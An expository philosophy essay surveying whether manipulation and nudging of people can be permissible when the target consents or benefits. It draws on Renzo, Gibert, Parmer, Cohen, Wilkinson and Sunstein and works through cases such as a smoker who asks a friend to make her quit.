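# Whether Manipulation Can Be Permissible When the Target Consents or Benefits

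## What manipulation, nudges and consent are

Manipulation is influence by trickery, by pressure or by going around the other person's reasoning. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or threats. In ordinary speech the word is nearly always a complaint, but people also manipulate one another out of kindness. A doctor may choose soothing words so that a frightened patient accepts an operation she needs. Sometimes the target (the person being influenced) has even asked to be manipulated. Philosophers disagree about whether such a benefit or request makes manipulation acceptable, partly because they use the same terms in different ways.

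Until recently, few philosophers studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), it came up mostly in discussions of consent, especially in medicine, because many medical ethicists think a patient's consent is invalid if the doctor manipulated her into giving it. Interest grew when governments took up "nudging", and again when people began to worry about websites and apps that learn what influences their users.

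Suppose Dana has smoked for years, wants to stop and keeps failing. She asks a friend to get her to stop "by whatever works". The friend might hide her cigarettes, exaggerate the risks of smoking, or make her feel guilty each time she lights up. Dana already knows why she should quit, and these tactics are non-rational means because none of them works by giving her a better reason. The encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes exaggeration and guilt, along with charm, nagging, sulking and making someone doubt her own judgment.

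### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, quote their definition: a nudge is any aspect of the "choice architecture", meaning the way options are laid out, that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A common example is an employer enrolling every new worker in a pension and letting anyone leave by filling in a form. More people will usually save under that rule than if they had to fill in a form to join, because many people leave things as they are. A surgeon's wording can also be a nudge. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation when the surgeon says the survival rate is 90 per cent than when the surgeon says the death rate is 10 per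 cent, though the two figures are equivalent.

Schmidt and Engelen do not count plain information as a nudge, though other writers call things like nutrition labels "informational nudges". They also exclude financial incentives, such as paying pregnant women to quit smoking, because these change the incentives attached to the options. By that standard, the friend who hides Dana's cigarettes goes further than nudging, at least if she has to search the house or buy another packet. Putting them on a high shelf would be closer to a nudge.

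There is no consensus on whether nudges manipulate. Defenders often point out that some influence is inevitable, since a surgeon has to present the figures one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Jones cannot help bumping into people in a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, focuses instead on the nudger's aim. An employer who automatically enrols workers in a pension, and is glad to see those with good reasons opt out, is not trying to control them. So the same pension rule might be manipulative in one firm but not in another. "Steering" is a useful neutral term for influencing people toward a particular choice, whether manipulatively or not.

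### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is commonly thought to bypass reason, but hardly any influence in daily life does so completely. Subliminal advertising would seem a clear case if it worked as people imagine, with a message too brief to notice sending someone out to buy a Coke without any thought. Dana, however, feels guilty, considers the feeling and puts the cigarette out, so her guilt works through her deliberation. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would take in too much. It would include dressing up for an interview, since a good suit does little to justify the impression it is meant to make.

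Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A nutrition label is not manipulative because it is in the open, but putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. Guilt-tripping is harder to classify because it can be done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father openly and repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to work covertly and failed, but Klenk thinks it odd that an act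 should stop being manipulation because the target happened to see through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, a friend who announces and explains every tactic to Dana beforehand is not manipulating her.

On the trickery account, manipulation resembles lying but isn't limited to false beliefs. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the influencer takes to be its ideal setting. For example, Hansel chose the restaurant last time, but he sulks so that Gretel will give his wishes more weight than they deserve tonight. The same method can be innocent if it moves the lever toward the ideal. A friend who exaggerates the risk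 of cancer to Dana, who smokes, manipulates her, but describing the real risk vividly, so that she fears it as much as the friend thinks she should, is what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". Hiding her cigarettes may not be manipulation either, since Noggle excludes cases in which someone changes only the circumstances, which he compares to herding sheep rather than riding a horse. If Dana concludes, as the friend intended, that she has run out, however, the friend has caused a false belief. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that the account does not fit well-meaning nudgers. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food in front wants pupils to eat it, but has no particular wish that they choose it for bad reasons.

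Nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick, so some writers place manipulation on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986): a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it for the sake of the relationship. Most of these writers hold that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative, but not that all manipulation is pressure.

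On the "Mistake Account" in Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025), tricks and pressure are both manipulation because both lead the target into a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure gets the target to act akratically, that is, against her own better judgment, like a worn-down parent who buys the phone knowing that it is a bad idea. Dana is an awkward case for this account because she judges that she should quit smoking. Pressure that stops her smoking therefore pushes her away from akrasia, and it would seem to be manipulation only if the guilt itself is out of proportion.

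Klenk drops the requirement that the manipulator aim at any error, and defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of bringing this about without regard to whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for it. Such a manipulator can still care a great deal about the target, and can know that the target has excellent reasons for the response the manipulator wants. Parents of young children often act like this, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible. By this definition, Dana's "whatever works" comes close to a request for manipulation, since she is telling her friend to choose a method for its effect alone.

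Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any strict definition will succeed and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He traces the concept to the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more an influence intrudes on the target's mind, exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the target does not want, or departs from what one would expect in the situation. No fixed set of these features is necessary. On this view, Dana's request would make her friend's tactics less manipulative to begin with, because she wants the effect and partly expects the method.

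Noggle and Cohen comment on each other's accounts in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, and how to define manipulation remains unsettled. The broad definition, which counts trickery, pressure and bypassing someone's reasoning as manipulation, is practical because it covers both a friend's exaggeration and a friend's guilt-tripping, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

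### When manipulation is wrong

Whether an act is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, which would merge the two. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to that definition on the grounds that moral debate goes better when a word like "manipulation" refers to facts that can then serve as reasons for condemning something. The definition would also settle Dana's case by wording alone, because if her request made everything all right, nobody could have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues keep the questions separate when they call the cafeteria arrangement plausibly manipulative and add that a greater benefit might still justify it.

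Suppose that an interrogator can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, the interrogator must not do it, whatever the consequences. Few philosophers accept this view. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, there is always a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh it, as the lives at stake do here. The interrogator acts rightly, though an honest method would have been better if one had been available. If manipulation is presumptively wrong (the encyclopedia's term is "prima facie"), it is wrong unless something about the case cancels the presumption. Nothing about it is then wrong, so the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer an honest method, even if one is available.

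Marcia Baron has defended the view that manipulation is presumptively wrong, and pro tanto wrong if nothing cancels the presumption. The setting cancels it when a play works on its audience's emotions or an athlete misdirects an opponent, so this manipulation is not wrong at all. When manipulation is pro tanto wrong, other considerations may or may not outweigh the wrong. This view allows two defenses of Dana's friend. Dana's health might outweigh a wrong that the friend still does her, in which case the friend ought to have used honest encouragement if that would have worked. Or Dana's request might cancel the presumption, as sitting down to poker does for bluffing, and then the friend has no such reason to prefer honesty.

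In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption altogether. Cohen argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy (governing one's own life by one's own values and judgment), is present in every case. Cohen also argues that it is not pro tanto bad, because much human cooperation depends on it as a "social lubricant" where rational persuasion would fail. The argument relies on a broad definition of manipulation. Someone who defines it more narrowly could agree that putting a nervous guest at ease is valuable, deny that this is manipulation, and keep the presumption.

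Wronging people is also different from harming them. To wrong someone is to treat her in a way that gives her a complaint. A neighbour who reads Dana's diary and puts it back has wronged her, even if she never finds out and is no worse off. A good new bakery may ruin the old one next door without wronging its owner. So even if a manipulative nudge made its target better off, the target may still have a complaint about the way it worked.

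### Consent

Someone who consents waives a claim she holds against another person. Dana, for example, has a claim that other people not reach into her bag. If she tells her friend to take the cigarettes from it, the friend does not wrong her by taking them, but a stranger who took them would be stealing. The friend would also be stealing by taking her purse, because the waiver covers only what she agreed to. Valid consent removes the target's complaint about being manipulated, whereas benefit, if it justifies manipulation, outweighs a complaint that the target still has.

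Prior consent is permission that the target gives before the influence takes place. Dana gave it when she asked for help, but she named a goal and left the means open, so it is less obvious that she agreed to false statements about cancer. Hypothetical consent is permission that a person did not give but would have given if asked under stated conditions, such as being calm and well informed. Patricia Greenspan raises the possibility that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the process as well as the end. Later approval is a person's endorsement of an influence after it has worked on her. Dana would give it if she had never asked for help but thanked her friend after a year without cigarettes.

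Prior consent, approval and hypothetical consent are easy to confuse. Wilkinson suggests that some manipulation may not be "even a bit wrong" in the special case where people "agree to, or with" it, and recalls taking eight years to join a pension scheme and wishing there had been an opt-out one. Agreeing to a nudge means giving prior consent, while agreeing with it may mean only approving of it, before or after the fact. Wilkinson's wish is closest to hypothetical consent, because no employer had set up an opt-out default and so there was no nudge to permit or approve of.

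## Whether manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. Harm is still the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Swindlers and abusive partners, for example, use manipulation to get what they want at someone else's expense.

A person whom manipulation has helped needs a ground for complaint other than harm, and the usual one comes from Immanuel Kant. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) lists the Kantian objection that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, along with a separate objection about welfare.

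### Reasons as levers

Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. In 1980, the philosopher Thomas Hill found in Kant's discussion of respect the rule that one should "try to reason with others rather than to manipulate them". The argument behind the rule is that a person can weigh reasons and decide for herself, and respecting her means dealing with her through that ability. A manipulator instead uses whatever will produce the behaviour he wants, as if he were working a machine. On this argument, treating her that way is disrespectful even if she benefits.

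The second premise needs some defence, because manipulators often do offer reasons. Claudia Mills, in a 1995 article on manipulation in politics, answers that manipulators care about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Suppose Dana, the smoker, has a young son, and her friend tells her that the boy has started holding pencils like cigarettes. The story gives Dana a good reason to quit only if it is true, but it may work just as well if the friend made it up, and a manipulator in Mills's sense cares only about whether it works. The friend could fit this description while acting solely out of concern for Dana's health.

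The first premise is more problematic. Kant had a very intellectual picture of reasoning, and if respect means addressing only that kind of reasoning, every appeal to emotion is disrespectful. A parent who asks a child how she would feel if somebody took her toy would be manipulating her. Few people would accept this, so the argument needs a way to distinguish appeals to emotion that help a person see her reasons from those that make them harder to see.

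### Renzo on using someone's agency

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (Political Philosophy, 2025) offers a way to do this. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Helpful manipulation typically has the second result. If Dana quits because of an invented story about her son, she does what she has excellent reason to do, but not for any of the reasons she has. The child with the toy is different, because imagining the loss helps her understand why she shouldn't take other people's things.

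Renzo then argues that manipulation depends on the target's reasoning rather than switching it off. Unlike a pickpocket, a con artist needs the victim to consider the offer and decide to hand over the money, so the plan works partly through the victim's own thinking. Renzo says the manipulator takes over the target's practical agency (her ability to act on reasons) so that it is "turned against itself". Since Kant put rational agency at the centre of what makes people worthy of respect, Renzo considers using another person's agency for one's own ends a special form of using that person as a means.

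Renzo argues that this charge applies even to a manipulator who serves the target's own ends. Suppose Dana wants to quit smoking but has never asked anyone for help, and her friend tricks her into quitting. The friend has adopted Dana's happiness as an end, but has not treated her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes of such a case, and the end is that the other person reach her goal. This end differs from Dana's own goal because she could have postponed or dropped hers, and the trick was meant to prevent that.

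This answer depends heavily on the method of influence. A running coach also makes it her goal that a runner finish the marathon, and nobody thinks this wrongs him. Her goal would become an imposition if she pursued it by, for example, lying to him about his times. So the point about imposed ends can't by itself show that helpful manipulation wrongs people. It needs the earlier claim that manipulators exploit their targets' reasoning. That claim is also incomplete, because philosophers use "reasons" in several senses (moral or prudential, reasons as they are or as the person sees them), and it matters which of these the manipulator must interfere with.

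Still, the complaint Renzo describes is familiar, and it can arise even when every reason given is a good one. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes is true but withholds facts she thinks would mislead him. Bob agreed to the discussion and, if Anna is right, ends up believing the truth. Breakey nevertheless considers what Anna does a kind of manipulation. Bob might reasonably say that he wanted to weigh the withheld facts himself too.

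Michael Cholbi's account of paternalism helps explain what bothers people here. Paternalism is interfering with someone against her will for her own good. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) argues that the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for the target's, and so treats her as his inferior in the matter at hand. Withholding information for someone's benefit can also be paternalistic. On Cholbi's view, Dana's friend still claims to be better placed than Dana to get her to her own goal, even though Dana's trouble is willpower and the friend's may be no better.

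Cholbi also thinks such interference can be more or less objectionable, regardless of how much good it does. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might insist that she not give him birthday presents, or he might disable the pop-up advertisements on her computer that feed her compulsive spending. Cholbi finds the second more objectionable because it interferes more with how she runs her life. If he is right, a person who has benefited can still have a slight or serious complaint, and a larger benefit doesn't make that complaint less serious.

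### Tonya's resolution

Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which manipulation seems about as defensible as it could be. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning, perhaps a guilt trip about everyone who helped her move out. He is supporting her own decision, which matters a great deal to her future freedom.

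Noggle finds it plausible both that Irving does nothing wrong on balance and that he would have done better to find an honest way of helping. If both are true, the manipulation seems to be a pro tanto wrong that was outweighed by the danger to Tonya.

That inference is less secure than it looks, because honesty could be preferable for reasons unrelated to wronging Tonya. An honest conversation might give her arguments to use the next time she is tempted. A guilt trip hurts, and if she sees through it, she may stop trusting Irving when she most needs him. To find out whether the manipulation itself wrongs her, we need to imagine a case without these differences, in which both methods are certain to work, Tonya will never find out, and she will feel the same afterwards. Many people would probably still want Irving to be honest, and would think that manipulating her still wrongs her to some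 degree. But even this preference doesn't prove that it does, because the worse of two ways to act may wrong no one, as when someone gives a present grudgingly rather than graciously.

The case is a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Tonya ends up with more control over her life. They could deny that Irving did anything even slightly wrong. Or they could say that he reduced her autonomy for an evening but increased it over the years, so the loss explains the wrong and the gain explains why it was outweighed. This second reply assumes that later gains in autonomy can make up for earlier losses. Some people reject that assumption because they think it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even for the sake of increasing it.

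Noggle's Mistake Account gives a plainer explanation of the remaining wrong, namely that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. If Irving made Tonya feel guiltier than she had cause to, that was a mistake, but a small one compared with going back. This explains why the remaining wrong should be so slight. The account does less well at explaining why people tend to feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, since people who have merely got something wrong don't usually feel that way.

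Tonya's earlier decision matters a lot in the example. Noggle also mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own choices. The student may gain as much autonomy as Tonya does. But she had made no resolution for the teacher to help her keep, so the teacher's manipulation seems harder to justify than Irving's.

### Buss on choice and romance

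In a 2005 article, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate or deceive "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first argument is that manipulators leave the choice with the target. Irving doesn't lock Tonya in. He expects her to make up her own mind, and his plan depends on her doing so.

Renzo agrees with Buss that the target keeps her ability to choose. Buss takes this to show that the target's autonomy is intact, but Renzo thinks it is what allows the manipulator to exploit her.

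Defenders of autonomy can reply that governing one's life involves more than making choices. If someone sends a traveller to the wrong platform, she may choose a train freely, with her values and reasoning intact, and still end up in the wrong city. Her false belief has made her less able to reach an end she had chosen, and it is reasonable to call this a loss of autonomy. But this reply fits harmful manipulation much better than helpful manipulation. Tonya becomes more able to reach the end she chose. She has lost autonomy only if false beliefs and pressure compromise it in themselves, whatever their effects, and Buss has no obvious reason to accept that.

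In her second argument, Buss says that if manipulation were an assault on autonomy, we would expect autonomous people to reject all of it. She thinks they wouldn't, because a good deal of manipulation is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting try to seem less eager than they are, or arrange meetings that look accidental, and it might be hard for love to develop if everyone stopped doing such things.

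The natural answer is that these cases are not wrongful. If an autonomous person would consent to a little romantic scheming, it doesn't wrong her, and the objection to other manipulation stands. This answer preserves the link between autonomy and the wrong of manipulation, but it makes the wrong depend on whether the target would accept the manipulation. A defender of autonomy who gives this answer can no longer say that manipulation wrongs people whatever they think of it.

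### Gibert and the search for another right

Sophie Gibert thinks that innocent manipulation is common in business and sport, not only in romance. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right the target has, such as a right not to be misled. She holds that the wrong is "nothing over and above" this infringement, whereas the usual view is that manipulation is wrong because it makes the target's reasoning worse.

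Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out the cases on which Gibert relies. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the ties look cheap by comparison and he pays more for them. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. Each of these makes somebody reason worse. Gibert chose cases in which the target suffers no substantial harm and loses nothing else he had a right to, and her intuition is that nobody in them is wronged. If she is right about the saleswoman, who was after the customer's money, then it is hard to see why manipulating someone for his own good should wrong him merely because it affects his reasoning.

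Parmer defends the view that manipulation is "wrong by default", which is close to "presumptively wrong", and begins by questioning the intuitions. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should look for terms that suit them both and not mislead each other. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. Referees in American football penalise unsportsmanlike conduct, and sports fans complain about players who dive. So it is far from agreed that manipulation is innocent in these settings. This is a fair point about the settings, but it doesn't quite apply to the examples. No rule about misleading evidence prevents a lawyer from choosing a likeable expert, and many people who dislike diving wouldn't mind a taunt.

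The more important reply grants that the manipulation is innocent and explains why. Knocking people out is wrong by default, but boxers may do it to each other because both have entered a contest that allows it. Parmer thinks bargaining and litigation have similar conventions, which can be justified by the good they do for everyone. For instance, some defenders of aggressive lawyering argue that if lawyers don't have to disclose damaging evidence, they will investigate more freely and the court will end up with more evidence overall. Parmer doesn't vouch for that argument, but it is the kind of reason that could support a convention. People who take part give up their claim against being manipulated, but only within that practice.

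This explanation fits the basketball player better than the saleswoman. Players know they are in a contest and roughly what it allows. Parmer would treat sales the same way as negotiation, but many people walk into a shop without thinking they have entered a contest with the staff.

Gibert anticipates the appeal to conventions and objects that the permission would cover a suspiciously convenient set of methods. It is acceptable to play on a man's ego in a negotiation, but not to dredge up something shameful from his past so that he is too upset to bargain well. If he had permitted people to make his reasoning worse, both should be acceptable. Saying that he permitted only methods that infringe none of his other rights looks ad hoc. Parmer answers that permissions are always this selective. If an invited guest breaks down the door, his host can complain about the damage, though not about trespass.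 Likewise, the negotiator can complain that the other side invaded his privacy, even if he can't complain that it manipulated him.

Parmer seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it doesn't explain why joining a negotiation should waive that particular claim. Parmer concedes that explaining this would require a close look at how such activities work.

They also disagree about self-defence. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity, and nobody owes the man an apology afterwards. Gibert takes this as a sign that the negotiator didn't wrong him even slightly. But locking people up is certainly wrong by default, and nobody owes him an apology for that either, because he has forfeited his claim. So whether Irving owes Tonya an apology doesn't settle whether his tactic belongs to a wrongful type of act. Tonya has forfeited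 nothing, so if Irving doesn't owe her an apology, there must be another explanation.

Gibert's view also has trouble explaining why people constantly complain of manipulation as such. If she is right, the complaint is always really about something else, and she needs to say why so many people get this wrong. Parmer develops this objection with one of Gibert's own examples. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. But if she can introduce a right not to be misled whenever she needs one, it is not clear why she should refuse a right not to be manipulated. Her view is hard to test without an independent account of which rights people have.

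Renzo has replied to her too, in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). Free & Equal, the journal that published the article, describes it as a new formulation of the view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. So Renzo keeps the idea Gibert wants to discard, that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. The Molly case gives his view some support. The objectionable part seems to be that Molly got Tom to talk himself out of asking Sue, and we can see this without first deciding which of Tom's rights she infringed.

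### Cohen on tact

Shlomo Cohen goes further than Gibert and thinks manipulation seems bad only because people have the worst examples in mind. A Kantian could admit that manipulation works as a "social lubricant" and still call it disrespectful, but in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen argues that it need not be disrespectful. Treating someone as rational can involve what he calls soft power, and some respectful ways of dealing with people, such as play, don't consist in treating them as rational. He adds that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting people's privacy.

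A host might notice that one of her guests has been crying and start a story about her terrible holiday so that nobody asks him about it. By Hill's rule, she ought to reason with people instead. But the manipulation is what shows respect here, because announcing why she was changing the subject would humiliate the guest.

Renzo could deny that the host manipulates anyone, since she doesn't get her guests to respond badly to their reasons. Even if Cohen is right to use "manipulation" so broadly, someone still has to explain why some manipulation is wrong.

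Some of the disagreement is about whether the target has a complaint, not about what to call the manipulator's behavior. Suppose a manager flatters an anxious employee well beyond what her work deserves, to get her to apply for a promotion she would love to have. Renzo would say that the manager has used her. Cohen would say that playing on her insecurities doesn't by itself show disrespect, and that we would have to look at the rest of their dealings to decide.

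### When the target has agreed

Dana told her friend to use "whatever works". For Gibert and Cohen, her agreement matters less than one might expect. If manipulation is wrong only when it infringes another right, Dana had no separate claim against being manipulated to waive. Her words matter because they may waive other rights, such as her right that nobody go through her bag. For Gibert, it also matters whether they waive her right not to be misled, and "whatever works" is not very clear about that. On Cohen's view, too, the friend doesn't need permission merely because the tactics are manipulative. Buss's position is similar in one respect, since a duty that has little to do with autonomy doesn't obviously lapse because someone has made an autonomous request.

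Agreement matters most to those who think that manipulation is presumptively wrong. By Parmer's reasoning, if people can give up a claim against manipulation by sitting down to bargain, they should do so more clearly by asking to be manipulated. Dana could then object if her friend read her private messages to find out what she was ashamed of, but not to the guilt trip itself. Defenders of autonomy who excuse courtship because autonomous people would consent to it should also give weight to Dana's actual consent. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when wrong, violates the terms of a relationship, and friends can change those terms by agreement. Wilkinson's remark that agreed manipulation may not be "even a bit wrong" fits well with all of these views.

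Cholbi argues that consent removes the charge of paternalism, because interference is paternalistic only when it is unauthorised. But he counts manipulation as a separate wrong that paternalistic acts often involve. Given Dana's request, her friend may not have acted paternalistically, but may still have wronged her by telling the false story about her son.

Dana's consent seems to answer one of Renzo's objections to helpful manipulation but may not answer the other. He objects first that the manipulator imposes an end and denies the target the freedom to decide whether and how to pursue her own. But Dana chose both to quit and to let her friend push her, so it is hard to see what the friend imposes. Renzo also objects that manipulation turns a person's reasoning against itself, and this still happens to Dana. When she is trying to decide what to do with a cigarette in her hand, her friend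 has used a lie to make sure she reasons badly. Whether her earlier permission covers this depends on whether a person can authorise someone to use her reasoning in this way, which the answer to the first objection doesn't settle.

Suppose that on the day Tonya moved out, she had told Irving to stop her from going back by any means he liked. People who would still prefer him to use an honest method, given equal results and risks, think her request did not fully cancel the wrong of manipulating her, while those who no longer have that preference think it did.

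## The argument that benefit to the target can justify manipulation

Irving's guilt trip helped Tonya stay away from an abusive partner. Someone who defends him by citing this benefit could mean that he wronged her slightly but the benefit outweighed the wrong. Or they could mean that he didn't wrong her at all, because manipulation wrongs people only if it harms them.

Almost nobody defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it causes harm, because it excuses too much. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a doctor who gets a patient to sleep and exercise more by telling her that she will almost certainly go blind otherwise, though the doctor knows the risk is tiny. If the patient's health improved, the view implies that she would have nothing to complain about when she learned the truth, and neither would anyone else if the doctor did this to every patient. The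 view also makes wrongdoing depend on luck. A salesman who talks a pensioner into buying shares he thinks are worthless wouldn't have wronged her if they happened to go up.

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, points out that successful paternalism prevents a person from harming herself, so harm can't explain what is wrong with it unless nudging is harmful by definition. A defender of the principle could reply that manipulation is itself a kind of harm, but this would make the principle useless because there would be no harmless manipulation for it to excuse.

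Jason Hanna, who wrote a book defending paternalism, comes closest to this view. Hanna argues that intervening in someone's affairs is permissible as long as it serves her best interest and doesn't wrong anyone else. Someone could accept this claim about what is permissible and still think the doctor owes the patient an apology. Hanna also thinks that manipulation typically makes people deliberate worse, by getting them to act on bad reasons or overlook good ones, and that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein favour don't do this. So he defends those nudges largely by denying that they manipulate. The lie about blindness is clearly manipulative, and Hanna's principle would seem to allow it if it really served the patient's best interest.

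Moti Gorin's account makes it harder to defend nudges in this way. Lichtenberg reports that Gorin thinks failing to track reasons is the mark of manipulation. Workers who stay in a pension through inertia might have stayed in a bad one just as readily. So on this account, automatic enrollment could be manipulative even if the pension is excellent, and the pension's benefits would have to justify the manipulation.

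### Road markings and cigarette adverts

Wilkinson defends the outweighing view. He thinks a manipulative nudge is "wrong in one important way", but that enough benefit can justify a minor amount of manipulation. His example is dashed lines on a road that give drivers an illusion of speed, so that they slow down and crash less. He calls this a tiny amount of manipulation, if it is manipulation at all. He thinks manipulating people who haven't agreed to it is probably unethical if the benefits are less than major.

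The road markings seem easy to justify, partly because they protect other people. Lichtenberg makes the same point about seatbelt laws, which also reduce everyone's healthcare costs, so it is hard to tell how much of their appeal is paternalistic. If somebody painted the lines on a private track where a lone driver could hurt only himself, the lines would still seem fairly innocent, but many people would expect the owner to mention them.

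In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, Wilkinson considers a harder case. California's health department once paid for an advert in which a man in black tie lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts and she leaves. A voiceover says that researchers now think smoking is a leading cause of impotence. The advert plays on a common male fear, the men in it are remarkably young, and it blurs the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and impotence being a likely result of smoking. However, tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy.

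Wilkinson thinks this background matters. He contrasts the advert with a campaign that uses guilt and selective evidence to get women to have breast screening. As far as he knows, nobody has successfully manipulated women into avoiding screening, so that campaign would have no earlier manipulation to counter. The cigarette advert might counter it in either of two ways:

- It might free smokers from manipulation, for example by jolting them into thinking for themselves or making them distrust everything they hear on the subject. They would then gain autonomy, and there would be no loss for the health benefits to outweigh.
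- It might replace one manipulation with another. A smoker throws away his cigarettes because he is convinced that impotence is certain. He is no more autonomous than he was under the influence of the tobacco adverts, but no less so either, and he is healthier.

Wilkinson finds the replacement argument powerful but attaches conditions. The health department must not use worse methods than the tobacco companies did, and he thinks lying about health effects is worse than showing a cowboy without any words. People also care about things other than health. And smokers might have come to their senses on their own, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows whether they would have.

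Another problem with the replacement argument is that the health department's advert will also reach some men who ignored the tobacco adverts and decided to smoke after thinking about the risks. The department isn't replacing any manipulation in their case, so Wilkinson's defence doesn't cover them. Even where the defence applies, it shows only that the smoker is no less autonomous than before. Wilkinson admits he is drawn to the idea that the department still fails to respect the smoker, but thinks the smoker's better health might override this.

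In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein discusses a similar defence of frightening pictures on cigarette packets. He suggests that governments may perhaps "meet fire with fire", though he notes that some will answer that two wrongs don't make a right. He adds that if the pictures improve people's understanding of the risks, there is a good argument that they don't manipulate anyone.

### Autonomy and majority votes

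Nys and Engelen (2016), in *Judging Nudging*, defend nudging people towards their own health. They argue that many nudges aren't manipulative, and that manipulative ones can still be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy. They add that even a nudge that violates some people's autonomy can be the legitimate result of a genuinely democratic procedure. They recommend weighing each nudge against the alternatives rather than approving all nudging.

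The appeal to autonomy works best for people like Tonya, who have made a decision and need help sticking to it. Automatic enrolment in a pension might preserve the autonomy of a worker who has been meaning to join for years. It is less clear that it does so for a colleague who has never thought about pensions, and it works against the autonomy of one who has decided not to join but forgets to opt out. Employers usually can't nudge only the first of these workers, which may be why democratic approval looks attractive.

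Sunstein doesn't think a vote is enough to justify manipulation. If a legislature authorised subliminal advertising, citizens could still object that it insulted their dignity. He writes that the objection comes from individuals who don't want to be manipulated, and "the fact that a majority wants to manipulate them is no defense". But he accepts that a vote strengthens the case for mild manipulation, such as a vivid campaign against texting while driving.

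These positions are closer than they look, because a legitimate decision can still leave someone with a complaint. A town may have the right to build a bypass and still owe something to the man whose garden it ruins. Similarly, a vote may authorize a government to nudge people and still not show that each of them has benefited or has no reason to object.

### Sunstein's two objections

On the Kantian view, manipulation insults people's dignity even if it helps them. Welfarists judge acts by how well people's lives go. Their objection, according to Sunstein, is that manipulators replace the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who lack important information. He traces this concern to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who distrusted planners for much the same reason.

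The welfarist objection to manipulation rests on the risk that the manipulator will get things wrong, so it disappears if he can't. Sunstein imagines a manipulator who is kind, knows everything he needs to know and never makes mistakes. He says welfarists should celebrate this manipulator, although if people discovered the manipulation and hated it, their unhappiness would count against it. But few manipulators are like this, and choosing to manipulate is itself a reason for suspicion, because someone who cares about the target's welfare would normally try to persuade her. Sometimes there is a good reason to manipulate instead. Time may be short, or frightening pictures may save lives that plain facts wouldn't.

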